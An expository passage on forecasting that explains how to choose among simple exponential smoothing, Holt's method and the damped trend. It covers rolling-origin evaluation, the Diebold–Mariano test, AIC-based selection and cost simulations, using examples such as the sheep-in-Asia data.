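Large neural networks pretrained on many other series can forecast a new one without fitting, and they are often slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing. Ebrahim and colleagues compared several on 1,000 long monthly series from M4, forecasting 18 months ahead. The MASE was 0.916 for TiRex, 0.929 for Google's TimesFM-3 and 0.966 for automatic exponential smoothing, and the sMAPEs were 8.04, 8.05 and 8.45 respectively. The gap widened when the methods could use only the last 24 months of each series, with MASEs of 1.027, 1.046 and 1.129 respectively. Some of these models may have been trained on M4 data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US economic series for the 18 months from January 2025, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended. TimesFM-3's MASE on these series was 0.607, compared with 0.556 for an average of exponential smoothing,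 ARIMA and Theta, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much further than they actually went.

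## Testing the choice on your own data

The competition results are averages over thousands of series, but a forecaster usually has to choose a method for only a few. The most direct test is to forecast from earlier dates with both methods, using only the data up to each date, and compare the errors at the horizon that matters. On a single short series, this test often can't show whether simple smoothing or Holt's method is more accurate. The forecaster then has to rely on a general rule or consider how much harm a wrong choice would do.

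### Before fitting anything

The first step is to plot the data. Chatfield and Yar's strategy, as Gardner summarises it, is to look for trend, seasonality, outliers and changes in structure, choose a method to suit them, and then check whether its one-step errors are still correlated. A plot may show that the growth ended two years ago, that the whole trend is a single jump, or that exponential smoothing is the wrong method.

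The next step is to remove any seasonal pattern, because Holt's method may otherwise extrapolate the usual spring rise as growth. The seasonal factors at each forecast origin should come only from the data up to that origin. Factors estimated from the whole series would include information from the periods being forecast.

How to treat an outlier depends on its cause. Recording errors should be corrected wherever they occur. If the outlier is a real event that is unlikely to recur, such as one huge order, replacing it with a typical value in the fitting data keeps it from distorting the estimated trend. Real events should stay in the periods used for scoring, though, because surprises will affect future forecasts too.

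The horizon and the loss function should be chosen before any results are seen. The horizon should come from the decision that depends on the forecast. If new stock takes three months to arrive, the relevant error is the difference between the sum of the three monthly forecasts and actual sales over those months. The MSE is a suitable loss if an error of 10 units costs about four times as much as an error of 5.

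### Rolling the origin

A test on your own data can compare simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. Simple smoothing is worth testing separately, even though in theory it is the damped trend with φ set to zero. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Trend methods*, usually restrict φ to between 0.8 and 0.98, which rules out that case.

The first origin needs enough data before it for fitting. You fit each method to the data up to that origin, forecast every horizon of interest, and record the errors. You then move the origin forward one period, re-estimate the constants and starting values, and repeat until the data run out. The MSE at horizon h is the average of the squared errors h periods ahead over all origins.

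A series of N observations with its first origin at period n₀ gives N − n₀ − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h. Five years of monthly data with a first origin after three years give 24 forecasts one month ahead but only 13 a year ahead. Errors should be averaged separately for each horizon, since an average over all horizons mostly reflects the longest, where the errors are largest. Every method should also be scored on the same origins.

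### Sheep in Asia

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos run this test one year ahead on the number of sheep in Asia, in millions, from 1970 to 2007.

| Method | MSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 178 | 8.53 |
| Holt's method | 173 | 8.80 |
| Damped trend | 163 | 8.02 |

The damped trend has the lowest mean squared error (MSE) and the lowest mean absolute error. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos nevertheless call Holt's method best on MSE and simple smoothing best on mean absolute error, which is true only without the damped trend. They then choose Holt's method because the data clearly have a trend.

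Simple smoothing and Holt's method rank differently on mean absolute error and MSE because squaring gives more weight to large errors. Suppose a population grows by 1 million in each of three years and by 25 million in the fourth. A flat forecast from the latest value is too low by 1, 1, 1 and 25 million. A forecast that adds 5 million a year is too high by 4 million in each of the first three years and too low by 20 million in the last. The flat forecast has the lower mean absolute error, 7 against 8, but the higher MSE, 157 against 112. Adding the trend increases the error in the first three years but reduces the largest error, which has the most effect on the MSE. The sheep results would show this pattern if the population grew in occasional spurts.

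Fitted to all the data, Holt's method has an α of 0.9999 and a trend constant of 0.0001, which makes it almost a random walk with a fixed drift of 4.95 million sheep a year. The errors have a standard deviation of 12.6 million, so with 37 yearly changes, the standard error of the drift is 12.6/√37, or about 2.1 million. The estimated drift is more than twice its standard error, so by the break-even rule for a random walk, it looks worth including.

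Holt's lead in the test is only 5 units of MSE, partly because forecasts from the early origins had little data for estimating the drift. If the true drift is 4.95, leaving it out adds 4.95² = 24.5 to the MSE. Estimating it from n changes adds 12.6²/n, which averages 18.4 as n goes from 1 to 36. The expected lead is therefore about 6, close to the actual 5. With all 37 changes, estimation adds only 4.3, and the expected lead is 20. A rolling-origin test can therefore understate the value of a trend for the next forecast, which will use a longer history than any forecast in the test.

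The code also drops missing forecasts separately for each method, so if one of the trend methods failed on the shortest histories, the three averages cover slightly different years.

### Could the gap be chance?

The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each of the m origins, take the difference between the two methods' squared errors:

dₜ = (simple smoothing's error)² − (Holt's error)²

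If the methods are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic divides their mean, d̄, by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/m)

V = c₀ + 2(c₁ + … + cₕ₋₁)

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, and cₖ is their covariance with the differences k origins earlier. For forecasts one period ahead, V equals c₀. In a large sample, a DM value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

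The test needs far more forecasts than most series can supply. Take a random walk with drift b and random steps of standard deviation σ, and suppose the trended forecast uses the true drift. The flat forecast's error is then b plus the random step, and the trended forecast's error is the step alone. The difference in squared errors is b² plus 2b times the step, with a mean of b² and a standard deviation of 2bσ. For the mean of m differences to be two standard errors from zero, m has to be:

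m = 16σ²/b²

For the sheep figures, this is 104 years of forecasts. Holt's lead of 5 over 36 forecasts has a standard error of about 21, so it could easily be chance. With a drift of 0.2σ, the comparison would need 400 forecasts. The estimated drift reaches two standard errors with only 4σ²/b² changes, a quarter as many, so estimating the trend directly is more informative than comparing forecast errors.

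Longer horizons make the problem worse. Twelve-month forecasts from neighbouring months share eleven months of random events, so their errors are closely related, and 24 of them contain little more information than two separate years. The software that Gogas (2026) describes in *4Cast Lab* uses a standard small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by:

√((m + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/m) / m)

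With 24 forecasts, this factor is 0.98 one month ahead and 0.52 twelve months ahead. It can't help if the estimate of V is negative, because the test statistic then can't be computed. For example, four two-period forecasts with differences of 3, −1, 3 and −1 give c₀ = 4 and c₁ = −3, so V = −2. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse find that this happens frequently when there are few multi-period forecasts (*Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples*, 2017). Coroneo and Iacone give a version of the test that keeps the false positive rate correct with few forecasts (*Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, 2020), though no version can supply the information that more forecasts would provide.

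Gogas used simulations with 60 test months to measure how often a comparison of models finds a false improvement and how often it misses a real one. When the target was a random walk, so that no model could beat a forecast of no change, whichever of ten models did best on the test months appeared to beat it in 32% of the data sets. Choosing the model on earlier data and then requiring a significant Diebold–Mariano result cut this to 1% or less. But the same procedure detected a weak signal in only 5% of data sets and a strong one in 36%.

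An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence for a flat forecast. If Holt's method replaces simple smoothing only when its advantage is significant at the 5% level, simple smoothing will nearly always win. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated this practice with pairs of simpler and more complex models, though not smoothing methods. In a design based on US output with 100 observations, the complex model had the lower past MSE in 303 of 1,000 series. Requiring significance cut the number of times it was chosen to 58 but hardly changed the MSE of the final forecasts. In their main design, the test with its usual critical values favoured the simpler model too often, but in some other designs it helped.

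The Clark–West test is designed to compare a model with a simpler special case of itself. By adjusting for the noise in the larger model's estimates, it detected Gogas's strong signal in 85% of data sets. But a forecaster choosing between a flat and a trended forecast needs to know whether estimating the trend lowers the error with that noise included, which the test doesn't measure.

A company with hundreds of similar products can do better by computing the ratio of the two methods' MSEs for each product and combining the ratios. But a recession can affect all the products at once, so the test should cover forecast origins in different years.

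### Rules that choose automatically

Gardner and McKenzie's variance-of-differences rule requires no forecasts. It compares the variance of a non-seasonal series with the variances of its first and second differences. If the series itself has the lowest variance, the rule selects simple smoothing. If the first differences do, it selects the damped trend, and if the second differences do, it selects Holt's method. Gardner reports that, on the 1982 competition data, the rule selected something simpler than the damped trend for about 40% of series and was slightly more accurate than using the damped trend for every series.

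A straight line with slope b and noise variance σ² has a sample variance of about σ² + b²n(n + 1)/12 over n observations, and its first differences have a variance of 2σ². With 25 observations, the rule therefore switches from a flat forecast to a damped trend at a slope of about 0.14σ, not far from the one-step break-even slope of 0.113σ for Holt's method with γ = 0.2. But the second differences have a variance of 6σ², so the rule should almost never pick Holt's method for a fixed line, however steep. When Taylor tried the rule on the monthly M3 series, it also classed some clearly trending series as having no trend because they were so variable.

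Tashman and Kruk (1996) compared the variance rule with a shortened set of expert rules and with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. They used 103 short annual series and 29 series from another competition. By Gardner's account, the procedures often disagreed about the best method for a series. The variance rule and the expert rules were about equally accurate, and both beat the Bayesian criterion. All three had trouble identifying when simple smoothing or the damped trend was appropriate. The damped trend did better on strongly trended series than on those for which the procedures recommended it.

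Most software now uses Akaike's information criterion, or AIC. With normally distributed errors, it is, apart from a constant:

AIC = n ln(in-sample MSE) + 2k

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of estimated quantities. The method with the lowest AIC is preferred. As Zaborowski and colleagues describe, the exponential smoothing function in R's forecast package compares 15 models by default and selects one using the AICc, a small-sample version of the AIC.

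Holt's extra smoothing constant and starting value add 4 to its AIC, so with 40 observations it must reduce the in-sample MSE by more than 9.5% to have the lower AIC. If the parameter count leaves out starting values, the threshold is 4.9%. In *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, Snyder and Ord (2009) call whether to count starting values a puzzle and weigh arguments on both sides.

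Costantini and Kunst note that, in a large sample, using the AIC to decide whether to add one parameter amounts to a significance test at almost the 16% level. The AIC would include a drift if its estimate were more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. This threshold is closer than that of a 5% test to the break-even point, where the true drift equals one standard error.

The AICc can select a trend too often. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) simulated 128,000 series from exponential smoothing models, half of them without a trend. The AICc chose a trend for about 23% of the trendless series and missed about 4% of the real trends. A neural network trained on similar simulations made these mistakes for about 2% and 7%, respectively. The network made fewer mistakes overall, but finding the true model doesn't necessarily lower the MSE, since a weak trend may not be worth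 estimating. Selection mistakes do reduce forecast accuracy, however, as Hyndman showed in the simulation described earlier from *It's time to move from what to why* (2001), where simple smoothing was the right method for every series.

The evidence on whether AIC selection improves forecasts is mixed. *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* (Billah, King and colleagues, 2005) compared AIC selection with validation on withheld data and with always using the most general suitable method. AIC was the best basis for automatic selection in simulations and on M3 series. Snyder and Ord also found it slightly better on average than validation on withheld data.

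Gardner used a harder benchmark, the damped trend applied to every series. The table compares this benchmark with using the AIC to choose from a large set of models. The 1982 figures are MAPEs and the M3 figures are sMAPEs.

| Series | Damped trend throughout | AIC selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1982, all horizons | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| 1982, 18 months ahead | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| M3 yearly | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| M3 quarterly | 9.3 | 9.9 |
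| M3 monthly | 14.6 | 14.5 |

AIC selection brought no overall gain in four of the five rows and almost none in the fifth. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the studies fitted their models and handled seasonality. Still, the result fits the simulations, because a false trend adds the most error at long horizons, and damping limits that error. This may also explain why Billah and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, if their general method projected an undamped trend.

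More elaborate rules for selecting a method have not clearly improved accuracy either. Collopy and Armstrong built an expert system of 99 rules, and Vokurka and colleagues later automated the idea. On 126 annual series from the 1982 competition, Gardner found that using the damped trend for every series was more accurate than either system at every horizon. A later version with 64 rules did slightly better than the damped trend on M3's annual data and about as well on the rest of the M3 data.

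A forecaster who has chosen a method gains little by reconsidering it every month. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) forecast 47,982 monthly M4 series three months ahead from 36 successive origins, choosing among exponential smoothing models by AICc. Compared with choosing again every month, choosing once and then only refitting the constants raised the average MASE by 0.87% and took 6% of the computing time. Choosing again every eighth month raised the average MASE by 0.06%.

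Katz also tried switching whenever another model did even slightly better on the latest 12 observations, which raised the error by as much as 3.4%. A small lead over so few observations is weak evidence that the other model is better. When Katz waited for a large lead and then chose again by AICc, instead of adopting the leading model, the forecasts were slightly more accurate than with a fixed schedule alone. Monitoring the current model's one-step errors did no better than a fixed schedule with as many searches, and a signal from in-sample AIC did not predict worse forecasts.

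### When cost decides

A company can avoid having to choose an error measure by simulating what each forecasting method would cost. Adshead and Price (1987) did this for a British maker of industrial fasteners with annual sales of £4 million. As Gardner describes it, they modelled six manufacturing operations on 33 machines and added up the costs of holding stock, running out of stock and paying overtime. The cost of running out was hard to estimate, so they tried several assumptions about it. Simple smoothing was cheapest under all of them, and the company adopted it.

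The trended methods in that study were Brown's one-constant version of Holt's method and a quadratic method that does very badly in accuracy tests. Adshead and Price did not try the damped trend, so their result is evidence only against projecting growth without damping.

Gardner (1990) did test the damped trend, in the Navy inventory study mentioned earlier, by simulating a system of more than 50,000 items with nine years of daily demand data. At an inventory investment of $420 million, the damped trend cut the average delay in filling backorders by 19% compared with simple smoothing, and it did best at every level of investment. The study cost $150,000, mostly for programming, and the Navy chose to use the improvement to reduce inventory rather than shorten delays.

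The best method can differ between products in one warehouse. Flores and colleagues (1993) calculated what forecasts for 967 items at an electronics distributor cost in excess stock and lost profit on missed sales. Simple smoothing with a fixed constant was best for items with margins above 10%. For items with lower margins, the median of past demand was cheaper, because a forecast that is often too low costs little when each missed sale loses little profit.

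A rough calculation can show whether a full simulation is worth running. If safety stock is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast errors, and the errors average zero, cutting the MSE by 10% reduces that stock by about 5%. On a small budget, the saving may not justify the work of changing systems.

### Common mistakes and their signs

In-sample fit favours Holt's method because it has more parameters to adjust. A post-sample error much larger than the in-sample error suggests overfitting. The sheep data show little sign of this, with a standard deviation of 12.6 for the fitted errors and a rolling-origin RMSE of 13.2. A high R², the share of variation that the forecasts account for, does not show that the selected model is better than a simpler one. In Gogas's random-walk simulations, the selected model had a test-period R² of at least 0.5 in more than 90% of data sets, although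 it could not really beat a forecast of no change.

A result from one forecast origin may depend on a single unusual month. Moving the origin back by a few periods can show whether it does. If the winner changes, it is best to treat the methods as tied until more origins separate them. For a group of products, a useful check is to recompute the scores without the product with the largest sales. If that reverses the ranking, the comparison has probably pooled squared errors in their original units, as the 1982 competition did.

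Runs of errors with the same sign often mean that the forecasts ignore a trend. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos list yearly passenger numbers for Australian airlines from 1990 to 2016. A forecast that repeats the previous year's figure, which is simple smoothing with α = 1, is too low in 22 of 26 years. If high and low errors were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand series.

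Holt's method also produces runs of errors in the same direction when its slope is wrong. On the same series, its forecasts were too high every year from 1994 to 2001. Passenger numbers grew by about 0.8 million a year in that period, while the fitted slope stayed at 2.1 million. A smaller slope would have reduced these errors, but a flat forecast would have been too low in most of those years.
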